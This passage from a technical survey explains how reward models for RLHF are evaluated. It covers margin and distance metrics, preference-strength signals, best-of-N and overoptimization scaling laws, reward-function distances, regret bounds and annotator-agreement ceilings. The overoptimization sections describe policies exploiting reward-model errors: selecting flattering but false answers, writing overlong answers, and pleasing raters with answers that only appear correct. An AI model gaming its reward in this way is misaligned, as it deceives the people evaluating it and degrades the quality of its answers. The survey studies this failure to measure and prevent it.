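Dividing the mean margin by the standard deviation of the margins removes the dependence on scale. In the example, this gives 0.31 before and after doubling. The mean margin isn't a proper score, because on a pair that 70% of annotators prefer one way, the expected margin is 0.4 times the model's margin, so overstating the preference raises it without limit. Developers can track the mean margin alongside accuracy while training a single model. If the margin rises while accuracy stays flat, the model is mostly increasing the scale of its scores.

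RewardBench 2 uses margins more carefully in its Ties domain, which contains prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should give all seven colours similar scores and any other answer a clearly lower one. Malik and colleagues combine two tests. In the first, every right answer must outscore every wrong one. In the second, the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right answers.

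Suppose a model scores red 5.0, green 4.6, blue 4.2 and the wrong answer, brown, 3.9. It passes the first test but fails the second, because blue leads brown by only 0.3 while red leads blue by 0.8. Multiplying all the scores by ten would change neither result, so the measure works across models with different scales. It also needs no human judgements of preference strength, since equally correct answers should get about the same score.

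A reward model can do well on the rest of the benchmark and poorly on Ties. Skywork's reward model based on Qwen3-4B scored 92.2 on Safety and 96.6 on Focus but only 67.4 on Ties. LMUnit-llama3.1-70b, a language model used as a judge, had the highest Ties score among the leading models, at 90.6. Training data can also greatly affect the Ties score. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and got 62.4 with the Tulu preference data, 56.0 with the Skywork data and 87.6 with both.

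The second test is meant to make a policy learn more from the difference between right and wrong than from an arbitrary preference for red. But passing it doesn't guarantee variety. Suppose a model scores red 0.4 higher than green and every right answer 1 higher than every wrong one. The model passes, but at a KL penalty of β = 0.05 the best policy would multiply the odds of "red" over "green" by e^8, or about 3,000.

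### Pearson Distance Correlation

All these measures mix magnitude with direction. Kaufmann and colleagues wanted one that isolates magnitude, so they proposed the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC). It requires a true value u for every item, which they call its utility, and compares it with the model's score û. For two items X and X′ drawn at random,

PDC = correlation between |u(X) − u(X′)| and |û(X) − û(X′)|

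Taking absolute values removes the information about which item is better, leaving only whether pairs with a large true difference also have a large difference in the model's scores.

If three answers have true utilities of 4, 1 and 0, the distances between them are 3, 1 and 4. A model that scores them 3, 2 and 0 has distances of 1, 2 and 3. Its accuracy is 100%, but its PDC is only 0.33, because it makes the gap between the first two answers too small and the gap between the last two too large. A model that scores them −4, −1 and 0 has a PDC of 1, even though it ranks every pair in the wrong order.

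Kaufmann and colleagues prove that the measure has four properties:

- **Affine invariance.** Multiplying all scores by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the PDC unchanged.
- **Distance sensitivity.** The PDC rises as a straight line fits the relation between true and predicted distances better.
- **A known scale.** A PDC of 0 means that the distances are uncorrelated and a PDC of 1 that they are proportional up to a constant.
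- **Ordinal independence.** Two models that predict the same distances get the same PDC, however often each gets the order wrong.

They illustrated these properties with 1,000 items whose utilities followed a normal distribution. Starting from perfect predictions, they flipped the sign of the predicted difference for a growing share of pairs, and the PDC stayed at 1. When they instead shuffled the sizes of the differences among a growing share of pairs, the PDC fell steadily, reaching about 0 when all pairs were shuffled. Calibration error got worse in both tests, and it also changed when they replaced each utility u with 2u + 5.

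The shuffling test makes the zero point look more useful than it is. It changes each pair's difference separately, which a reward model can't do because it gives each answer one score. If A scores above B and B above C, the distance from A to C has to be the largest of the three. A model that orders many items correctly will therefore get many of the distances roughly right, even if it has learned nothing about preference strength. For normally distributed utilities, a model that scores each item by its rank alone has a PDC of 0.94. A PDC well above zero may therefore partly reflect good ordering. The problem is smaller when each prompt has only two answers, because no third answer constrains the distance between them.

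Real preference data pose a larger obstacle because nobody knows the true utilities. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a Bradley-Terry model on all of a large dataset and treating its scores as the true utilities when testing models trained on small parts of it. This can show which method learns more from limited data, but it can't reveal an error in magnitude that the full-data model shares with the models being tested.

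### Asking annotators how strong a preference is

A more direct approach is to ask annotators how strong their preference is. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) had annotators say whether the chosen answer was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. On Meta's own test set for helpfulness, the helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotators on about 81% of the "significantly better" pairs, 68% of the "better" pairs, 61% of the "slightly better" pairs and 55% of the rest. Agreement was much higher for strong preferences, so the grades evidently carry information. The overall accuracy, about 63%, depends heavily on how many pairs fall into each grade.

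Meta's researchers also used the grades in training. They subtracted a required lead g from the margin, with a larger g for stronger preferences:

−ln σ(m − g)

With g = 1, a pair with a margin of 1 has a loss of 0.693 instead of 0.313, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. This improved accuracy, particularly on pairs with clear differences, but σ(m) no longer estimates the probability of a preference. If every label had g = 1, the best margin for a 70% preference would be about 1.43, and σ(1.43) is about 81%.

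*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released comparisons in which annotators graded the strength of each preference on a three-point scale. It tested a loss that requires the preferred response to lead by a margin against one that multiplies each pair's loss by its grade, so that a strong preference counts up to three times as much as a slight one. The weighted loss worked better, and a model that combined it with training on separate quality ratings led the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024 with a score of 94.1.

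*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to give scores an absolute meaning. Ordinary Bradley-Terry scores provide no threshold above which an answer is good enough. Its method has the model predict a probability for each rating on a fixed scale and uses labels of good, normal or bad to tie the ratings to quality. Across four model sizes, adding these labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points. This gain is small, but a usable threshold may be valuable in itself. The method counts a preference only when one rating is strictly higher, so if two answers are each equally likely to get a 7 or an 8, each has a 25% chance of winning and there is a 50% chance of a tie. An evaluator has to divide the tie probability between the two answers before testing calibration.

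### Noisy signals and different annotators

One objection to all such data is that people use grades differently, so one annotator's "slightly better" may be another's "significantly better". Response time, which takes no extra effort to record, has the same problem. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, but some people decide quickly even when their preference is weak.

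ResponseRank, Kaufmann and colleagues' training method, tries to avoid this by using only the order of the signals within one annotator's work. It sorts that annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the model to give the faster ones larger margins. An imaginary comparison with a margin of zero always comes last, which pushes the real margins above zero and so also teaches the model which response is preferred. Training raises the probability of the rankings in the data. If two comparisons have margins of 2 and 1, the model gives a probability of 0.49 to the ranking with the larger margin first and 0.22 to the reverse ranking. With only one comparison to rank, the loss is identical to the Bradley-Terry loss.

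Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on simulated choices with known utilities. In the setting below, all labels were correct and response times depended exactly on the strength of the preference. They then multiplied the times in each of five groups by a random factor to imitate fast and slow annotators. Each figure is an average over 100 runs with 50 training pairs.

| Method | PDC, equal speeds | PDC, different speeds | Accuracy, different speeds |
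|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, no response times | 0.52 | 0.53 | 77.7% |
| Fitting margins to the times directly | 0.70 | 0.23 | 64.2% |
| ResponseRank, all groups mixed | 0.65 | 0.42 | 73.3% |
| ResponseRank, within groups | 0.66 | 0.67 | 82.1% |
| ResponseRank, shuffled times | 0.30 | 0.27 | 69.0% |

The objection holds for raw measurements. Fitting margins to response times worked best when everyone was equally fast, but it was far worse than ignoring the times when people's speeds differed. Comparing times only within a group removed the problem. The result also supports the claim that magnitude helps with direction, since accuracy rose by more than four points although the response times added no information about which item won. Shuffled times gave worse results than no times. When Kaufmann and colleagues simulated noisier decisions with a standard psychological model of choice,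 the gain in PDC shrank to 0.06 and the gain in accuracy to 1.4 points.

Response times did not help on real data from MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair of answers and marked each preference as clear or slight. The times correlated with text length (0.47 for the typical annotator) but hardly at all with agreement among the four annotators (−0.08). Using stated preference strength, compared only within each annotator's work, raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points over Bradley-Terry training, which could easily be chance. Using agreement among the annotators raised it by 3.0 points and matched the accuracy of ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. Measuring agreement requires several judgements per pair, though, so using fewer pairs may not reduce the annotators' work.

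In a smaller experiment, Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on simulated control tasks, using differences in the true reward as the signal of preference strength, and then trained policies on those models. In a task where a car merges onto a motorway, the two kinds of reward model had nearly the same accuracy, but policies trained with ResponseRank averaged 12.0 to 12.4 points and the others 11.2 to 11.6. In three tasks with simulated walking and swimming bodies, the results varied too much between the five runs to support a conclusion.

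Agreement between people was the only signal of preference strength that clearly helped with language data, and it is close to what a calibrated Bradley-Terry probability predicts. But a vote of 70% to 30% can come from a population that mildly favours one answer, or from two groups with firm and opposite views. A model that gives each answer a single score produces the same margin in both cases. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* could in principle represent the second case by giving a disputed answer one peak of probability at a high rating and another at a low one.

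## The case for scoring the policy that the reward model produces

Accuracy and calibration describe how a reward model scores a fixed set of answers. But developers use the scores to change which answers the policy gives, and the reward model may be wrong about the new ones. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that in principle only the performance of the resulting language model matters. They built Preference Proxy Evaluations to estimate that performance with less compute.

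Accuracy also counts all wrongly ordered pairs equally, while optimization favours errors that overrate an answer. The answer that best-of-N selects may be good, or the reward model may have overrated it. With more answers to choose from, it is more likely that at least one is badly overrated. Underrating an already bad answer does no harm, because it would not have been selected anyway.

Suppose a policy gives an ordinary answer with a gold reward of 0.5 in 999 of 1,000 tries, and a flattering but false answer, worth 0, in the remaining one. The reward model scores the ordinary answers correctly but gives the false one a 1. It misorders only 0.2% of the pairs drawn from this policy, so a test on 500 pairs would contain about one error. The damage depends on how hard the developer optimizes:

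| Use of the reward model | Share of false answers | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.6% | 0.49 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 63% | 0.18 |
| Best policy with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 | 13% | 0.44 |
| Best policy with a KL penalty of β = 0.05 | 96% | 0.02 |

### Regret and the normalised drop ratio

Regret is the gold reward that a developer loses by optimizing the reward model under test instead of the gold reward. In theory, the comparison is with the best possible policy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, note that nobody can find that policy for a language model, and that it is hard to keep the amount of optimization constant. They therefore train one policy on the gold reward and another on the tested model, with identical settings, and compare the gains:

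normalised drop ratio = (G(tested) − G(start)) / (G(gold) − G(start))

G is the mean gold reward of each policy's answers. (The explanation under the formula in their paper swaps the two trained policies.) Suppose the starting policy averages 1.0, and training raises this to 3.0 with the gold reward and to 2.5 with the tested model. The ratio is then (2.5 − 1.0)/(3.0 − 1.0) = 0.75. Despite the name, higher is better. A negative ratio means that training on the tested model made the policy worse. The ratio is unreliable when even the gold reward brings little gain, as in the table above, where the starting policy is already almost the best available.

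Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same Llama model, flipping different shares of the training labels. They used each in turn as the gold reward for the others, which gave them many pairs for testing how well accuracy predicts regret.

### Best-of-K curves

A best-of-K curve shows how the quality of the selected answer changes as the reward model chooses from more answers. For each K, the evaluator draws random sets of K answers to a prompt, finds the answer in each set that the reward model scores highest, and averages the gold values of those answers. Frick and colleagues collected 32 answers per prompt from each of four language models, on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. A program marks each answer right or wrong. They left out prompts on which nearly all the answers were right or nearly all were wrong.

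Suppose a prompt has five answers, and the reward model ranks them, from the top, as wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong. It orders four of the six pairs of a right and a wrong answer correctly, an accuracy of 67%. Its curve is as follows:

| K | Selected answer is right | Set contains a right answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| 2 | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| 3 | 40% | 90% | 50 points |
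| 4 | 20% | 100% | 80 points |
| 5 | 0% | 100% | 100 points |

The curve rises at first because the reward model usually scores right answers above wrong ones. It then falls because larger sets are more likely to include the wrong answer that the reward model ranks highest. Where the curve drops below its K = 1 level, choosing with the reward model is worse than choosing at random. Frick and colleagues found falling curves for many reward models on MBPP-Plus, a set of programming problems.

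They reduce each curve to three numbers. The maximum is the curve's highest point, here 50%, and the end score is its value at the largest K, here 0%. A large drop from the maximum to the end score is a sign of overoptimization. The third number is the average squared error against the best available answer. When answers are either right or wrong, this is the average of the gaps in the last column, here 0.50. The maximum somewhat overstates how well a reward model would perform in practice, because a developer without gold labels would not know at which K to stop.

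The curves take little compute because they require no training, but 32 answers can't reveal rare errors. In the first example, where one answer in 1,000 was false, best-of-32 would choose a false answer only 3% of the time, so the curve would look almost flat.

### How optimization against a reward model first helps and then hurts

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI measured this effect systematically. Human raters would have had to cast a very large number of votes, so they used the six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold reward instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a policy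 against each reward model and tracked the policy's gold score.

The gold score first rose and then fell, although the policy's score under the smaller reward model kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured the distance from the starting policy as d = √KL and fitted these curves to the gain in gold reward:

best-of-N: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly it shrinks. Under best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is a gain of 1.25 at d = 2.5. Since the KL divergence of best-of-N is ln N − (N − 1)/N, this corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, but the best-of-N formula, which they chose using results up to N = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

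With larger reward models, the gold score peaked higher and took more optimization to start declining. More data also helped, though the constants did not follow a clean pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same data four times instead of once did not change the gold score, but using four times as much data raised it substantially. A larger policy gained less from optimization, probably because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

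Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of model size and amount of training data. They compared validation loss with the gold score after best-of-1,000 and found weak evidence for this hypothesis. If it holds, the loss on held-out pairs already predicts much of what a test of the policy would show. But all their reward models had the same architecture and were trained on the same noise-free labels, so the result may not extend to reward models from different developers.

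They explain the curves by distinguishing two kinds of error, both named after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the first, the score equals the gold reward plus independent noise, so high scores are partly luck. If reward and noise are both normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in score is a gain in gold reward. This kind of error slows the rise in gold reward but can't make it fall. A fall requires the second kind, errors that grow as the policy moves away from the training data. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and the policy may then write answers far longer than anyone wants.

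### What later work confirmed and changed

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the same decline occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve to results from DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold reward. That curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-N can get worse once N passes a threshold, and they observed this on school mathematics problems with a publicly available reward model.

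The effect of data size remained unclear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They also derived an upper limit on the gain in gold reward. It assumes that the gold rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)})

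M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With σ = 1 and p = 0.01, the limit is about 2.9 for 3,000 comparisons and 4.2 for 300,000, so collecting 100 times as many comparisons raises the limit by less than half. Developers should therefore let the policy move further as they collect more comparisons, but only in proportion to the logarithm of M.

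Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward each could reach. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99% of the variation, against 80% for √M and 57% for M. Plain ln M also explained 99%, so for that model the data are stronger evidence of slow growth than of the exact formula. The pattern held when noise changed a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the best policy under a KL penalty. They did not train a policy or collect human preferences.

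### Comparing reward functions without training a policy

Before RLHF became common for language models, researchers in robotics and simulated control wanted to predict regret without training a policy, so they tried to measure the distance between a learned reward function and the true one. Subtracting the rewards does not work, because multiplying a reward function by 100 moves it far from the original without changing which policies are better. Also, if all rewards are tiny, a function and its negative are close together but rank policies in reverse.

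Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which takes three steps:

1. Remove differences that can't change the best policy. In tasks with many steps, one such difference is a bonus for entering a state that the agent has to pay back on leaving it. For a language model that gives a single answer, this step amounts to subtracting the average score for each prompt.
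2. Draw a sample of situations and compute the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards.
3. Convert the correlation into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

If three answers have gold rewards of 4, 1 and 0 and a reward model scores them 3, 2 and 0, the correlation is 0.89 and the distance is 0.23.

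Gleave and colleagues proved that the regret is at most the product of a constant, the EPIC distance and a coverage factor. This factor is at least as large as the highest ratio of how often an optimal policy takes a step to how often that step occurs in the sample. A small distance therefore guarantees little if the policy often takes steps that are rare or missing in the sample. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that EPIC begins by evaluating the learned reward on combinations of states that were absent from the reward's training data, so the resulting values may be wrong.

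*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between reward functions with stronger guarantees than EPIC. Each distance is computed in three steps. The first removes, among other things, differences that average out over the possible results of an action. The second divides each reward function by a measure of its size, and the third measures the distance between the results. This distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, so a small distance rules out a large regret, and a large distance means that some choice of policies would produce a large regret. Skalse and colleagues measure regret relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, and show that EPIC gives no such guarantee for this measure.

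"STARC: A General Framework For Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions" compares 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. A STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. In a larger simulated task with a robot arm, sampling noise led to an estimated distance of 0.90 between two equivalent reward functions, whose true distance was zero. The estimates still put five reward functions in the expected order.

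Both methods need the gold reward, and STARC's guarantee depends on comparing the reward functions everywhere, which for a language model means on every possible answer. An evaluator can only score a sample of answers, so the problem of coverage remains.

### Why low error does not guarantee low regret

The reward model in this section's first example has a mean squared error of only 0.001 because its one large error affects one answer in 1,000. A policy that always gives the false answer gives it 1,000 times as often as the starting policy did, so the same error affects every answer. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves more generally that, in the worst case, the loss equals the average absolute error times the policy's coverage ratio. In the example, that is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, which is how far the reward model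 overrates the false answer.

Huang and colleagues proved that no method of choosing answers can avoid the problem entirely. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's answers, and let C measure how far a better policy departs from the starting one. A policy that always gives an answer that the starting policy writes once in 400 tries has C = 400. For any method, there is a case in which the regret against such a policy is at least

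¼√(C × ε²)

With C = 400 and ε² = 0.0025, the regret is at least 0.25, although the typical error is only 0.05. Part of the difficulty is that no method can pick out good but rare answers if the reward model has little reliable information about them. More generally, low training error does not guarantee low regret, as Fluri and colleagues state in the subtitle of a 2024 paper that Wen and colleagues cite.

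Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function called "Mirage" for a simulated maze. It was identical to the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it was higher than at the real goal. On the paths of an agent moving at random, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, compared with 0.069 for a reward learned from preferences, so Mirage was better by this measure. But policies trained on Mirage averaged −30.4 under the true reward, while those trained on the learned reward averaged −5.6. On a mix of random and expert paths, which included the out-of-the-way spot, Mirage's distance rose to 0.397.

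More data from the same distribution may not solve the problem. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) shows that the standard fit to preference data can approach the true reward while the policy that maximizes it still fails. A pessimistic version, which lowers the scores of answers that are poorly represented in the data, succeeds if the data cover the answers of a good policy. Choosing better data is another option. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds regret in terms of the error on the labelled answers and a coverage factor that can be arbitrarily large. It selects which answers to label to keep that factor small.

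These results weaken the case for any test on a fixed set of answers, but they show only that reward models can fail in this way, not how often ordinary ones do.

### Costs and weaknesses

Scoring the policy takes a lot of compute and many human votes. To test nine reward models, Frick and colleagues generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, trained nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and collected 12,190 votes on Chatbot Arena. Five versions scored 11 to 38 points higher than the original model. The other four scored 2 to 6 points lower, well within the margin of error. All nine reward models were popular and had good RewardBench scores, so the test revealed differences that their reputations did not. But it could not rank the bottom four, and a developer can't repeat it for every small change to a reward model.

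The result also depends on the optimizer and its settings. In the first example, the same reward model looks harmless with β = 0.1 and disastrous with β = 0.05. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-N for the same gain, and reached a higher peak in gold reward. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

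The starting policy also affects the result. Gleave and colleagues tested two reward functions, each learned together with a policy. Those policies had average returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained from scratch on the same reward functions averaged −27.3 and −30.7.

Errors in a reward model can even improve the policy. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified policy in which the push towards an answer equals its probability times its advantage (its reward minus the current average). Suppose a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.6 and a probability of 50%, the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, and all other answers have a reward of 0.2. The average is about 0.41, so the initial push is 0.096 towards the mediocre answer and 0.006 towards the best one. Training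 can stall near the mediocre answer for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives that answer a low score prevents this stall. With limited training, its policy could be better than one trained on the gold reward, which would give a normalised drop ratio above 1.

The choice of gold reward can also change the conclusion. When Wen and colleagues used a gold reward model trained on unaltered labels, the gold score hardly declined under best-of-N. With a gold reward model trained on data with 15% of the labels flipped, the score fell for nearly all the tested models. In both cases, the tested models agreed with the gold reward on roughly 70 to 80% of pairs. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models tend to resemble one another, so results from a synthetic test may not carry over to people. A synthetic test also leaves out the errors of human raters, who sometimes choose an answer that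 only appears to do what they wanted.

Finally, a bad policy doesn't show whether the reward model or the training was at fault. A faulty reward can also go unnoticed because the policy it produces is good. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a reward function that ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unavailable, it chooses C instead of B.

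If a policy does badly and a gold reward is available, a developer can narrow down the cause by training a second policy on the gold reward with the same settings. If the second policy also does badly, the training is probably at fault. If it does well, and the first policy's score under the tested reward model rose while its gold reward fell, the reward model is the likely cause. With human preferences, there is no gold reward to train on, but the developer can still ask people to compare answers from before and after training, and check whether they prefer the new answers when the reward model's score has risen.

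## What an accuracy figure means: chance, annotator agreement and the ceiling

A reward model with a pairwise accuracy of 70% may be mediocre or nearly perfect. To tell which, an evaluator needs to know how a rule that ignores the quality of the answers and an ideal model would each score on the same labels. The ideal model scores below 100% whenever annotators disagree, because no model can predict a label that depends on which annotator gave it.

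### The floor: chance and simple rules

Random guessing scores 50% on pairs and 25% when there is one right answer and three wrong ones. A rule based only on length can score above or below chance. On Preference Proxy Evaluations, where each pair has a correct and an incorrect answer from the same language model, Frick and colleagues tested a baseline that always chooses the longer answer. The baseline averaged 46%, compared with 69% for the best reward model.

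The baseline scored well below its average on the programming problems, at 31%. On tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and instruction following, it scored between 48% and 52%, so length was almost no help in identifying the better answer. Always choosing the shorter answer would score about 69% on the programming problems, better than 14 of the 15 reward models and AI judges that Frick and colleagues list. A reward model that scores 58% on these problems is therefore better than guessing but worse than always choosing the shorter answer. Nobody would know in advance to prefer shorter answers, but a reward model trained on similar pairs could learn to do so.

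Evaluators can look for such shortcuts by training a small classifier on surface features alone. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, did this for answers that either meet or ignore one user's wishes. One classifier used only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", and another used only features such as sentence length and punctuation. The classifiers distinguished the two kinds of answer with 61 to 65% accuracy. Ma and colleagues conclude that style doesn't reliably reveal the preferred answer. Still, a reward model could score in the low 60s on this benchmark from style alone, without using any information about the user, and several of the models they tested score in that range. The score achievable from style alone may be higher if the classifiers judged answers one at a time. With normally distributed scores, comparing the two answers in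 a pair would raise 61 to 65% to about 66 to 71%.

### How disagreement lowers the ceiling

Suppose that a share p of annotators would choose answer A over answer B, and that one annotator, drawn at random, labels the pair. A model that knows p can do no better than choose the more popular answer, which matches the label with probability

max(p, 1 − p)

The average of this over all pairs is the accuracy ceiling. Two annotators drawn at random agree if both choose A or both choose B, which happens with probability

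p² + (1 − p)²

If p is 80% for every pair, two annotators agree 68% of the time, but the ceiling on accuracy is 80%. The ceiling is higher because an annotator sometimes picks the minority response, while the ideal model always picks the majority one.

Many datasets use the majority of several votes as the label. A majority depends less on luck than a single vote does, so it is easier to predict:

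| Share preferring A | Two annotators agree | Ceiling, one vote | Ceiling, majority of three | Ceiling, majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50.5% | 55% | 57.5% | 59.3% |
| 65% | 54.5% | 65% | 71.8% | 76.5% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 95% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

Evaluators rarely know p, but they can measure agreement by asking two people to label the same pairs. An agreement rate a does not determine the ceiling. For single votes, it only limits the ceiling to a range:

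a ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If c is the ceiling on one pair, agreement on that pair is c² + (1 − c)². Solving for c gives the upper limit, the expression on the right. Agreement curves upward as a function of c, so a mixture of easy and contested pairs has higher agreement than a uniform set with the same average ceiling. The upper limit is therefore exact only if annotators split in the same proportion on every pair. The lower limit is exact if annotators are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair, because agreement and the ceiling are then equal on each pair (100% or 50%).

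Two datasets with the same agreement can therefore have different ceilings. If p is 95% on half the pairs and 55% on the other half, agreement is 70.5% and the ceiling is 75%. If p is about 82% on every pair, agreement is still 70.5%, but the ceiling is 82%. If annotators are unanimous on 41% of pairs and evenly split on the other 59%, agreement and the ceiling are both 70.5%.

Collecting more than three votes per pair narrows the range. A third vote adds no information, because the share of pairs on which three annotators are unanimous is always 1 − 1.5(1 − a), where a is the agreement rate. With five votes, two datasets with the same agreement rate can have different proportions of 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 splits.

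### Independent annotators

These formulas assume that each label is an independent draw from the same pool of people. If annotators confer, or see the same suggestion from an AI model, they agree more often than independent annotators would, so the calculated ceiling is too high. If a few people supply all the labels, a reward model may learn their individual habits and score above the ceiling for the wider pool.

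When there are few annotators, it also matters whose labels the model has to match. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked three doctoral students to compare answers to 300 Chinese prompts. Each pair of students agreed on 77 to 80% of the prompts. DeepSeek V2.5, one of six language models that judged the same answers, agreed with one of the students on 90%. A model can therefore agree with a person more often than people agree with each other.

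That student may have been the most reliable of the three. If each student independently picks a shared best answer with some fixed probability, their agreement rates imply probabilities of about 86%, 90% and 87%. A model that always picked the shared best answer would then agree with the second student 90% of the time. DeepSeek's agreement with the three students averaged 84%, which is above the students' average agreement with one another (78%) and below the highest ceiling compatible with that agreement (88%). The formula is only approximate here because the students could also declare a tie.

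### Agreement and accuracy in early RLHF

Early RLHF projects reported annotator agreement as well as reward model accuracy. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on comparisons of summaries. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the hired annotators 77%. They also tested the reward models on summaries of news articles, which were not in the training data. The larger model matched the annotators' choices on 66.5% of pairs, while the annotators agreed with each other on 66.9%.

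*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, reported that the annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and those in a separate group 77.3% of the time. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of annotators whose labels they had trained on, and 69.6% of other annotators' choices.

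In both projects accuracy was close to annotator agreement, so the reward models had roughly matched a typical annotator. An ideal model might have done much better, because the ceiling lies between 67% and 79% for the news summaries and between 73% and 84% for InstructGPT.

Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, yet the paper's preference models predicted roughly 70% of the crowdworkers' choices. The researchers and crowdworkers may have had different standards, so crowdworkers may have agreed with each other more than 63% of the time.

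### Ceilings in recent papers

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to write criteria for judging long research reports. Three experts voted on each of 5,651 report pairs, and the majority vote became the label. The best system chose the preferred report in 65.7% of held-out pairs. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which Lv and colleagues call a practical upper bound. They conclude that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs, not from a limit in the model.

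The data don't support such a strong conclusion. When the labels are majority votes of three, 71.4% agreement is compatible with any ceiling from 71.4% to about 92%. The low end would require all experts to agree on 43% of the pairs and to choose at random on the other 57%. The system could therefore be anywhere from 6 to about 26 points below the ceiling.

A fourth expert would match the majority of the other three on between 71% and 78% of pairs, so the system is probably somewhat worse than an expert. The system's accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points because the test set contains only a tenth of the pairs. Agreement between experts depends on which pairs the researchers choose. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each question to make the comparisons difficult, and the same experts would presumably agree more often when comparing a good report with a bad one.

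### The leave-one-out ceiling in TASTE

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) calculate a ceiling differently in *TASTE*. Panels of five professional designers compared posters, logos and other designs from four image generators on nine criteria, such as typography and colour. All five designers agreed on 17.3% of the pairs, 36.1% split four to one, and 46.6% split three to two. A small model trained on these data matched the panel's majority on 61.1% of held-out pairs. Zhu and colleagues compare this with a "leave-one-out" ceiling of 74.1%, which they describe as how often one designer matches the majority of the other four.

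Their formula instead averages the winning side's share of the votes (100%, 80% or 60%), so each designer's own vote helps to form the majority. Five designers who tossed coins would score about 69% by this formula. Leaving out the designer's own vote lowers the score for a three-to-two split from 60% to 30%. Each designer on the winning side then faces a two-to-two tie among the others, which counts as half a match, and each designer on the losing side faces a three-to-one majority for the other design, which counts as no match. The average is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. Over all pairs, the true leave-one-out figure is about 60%.

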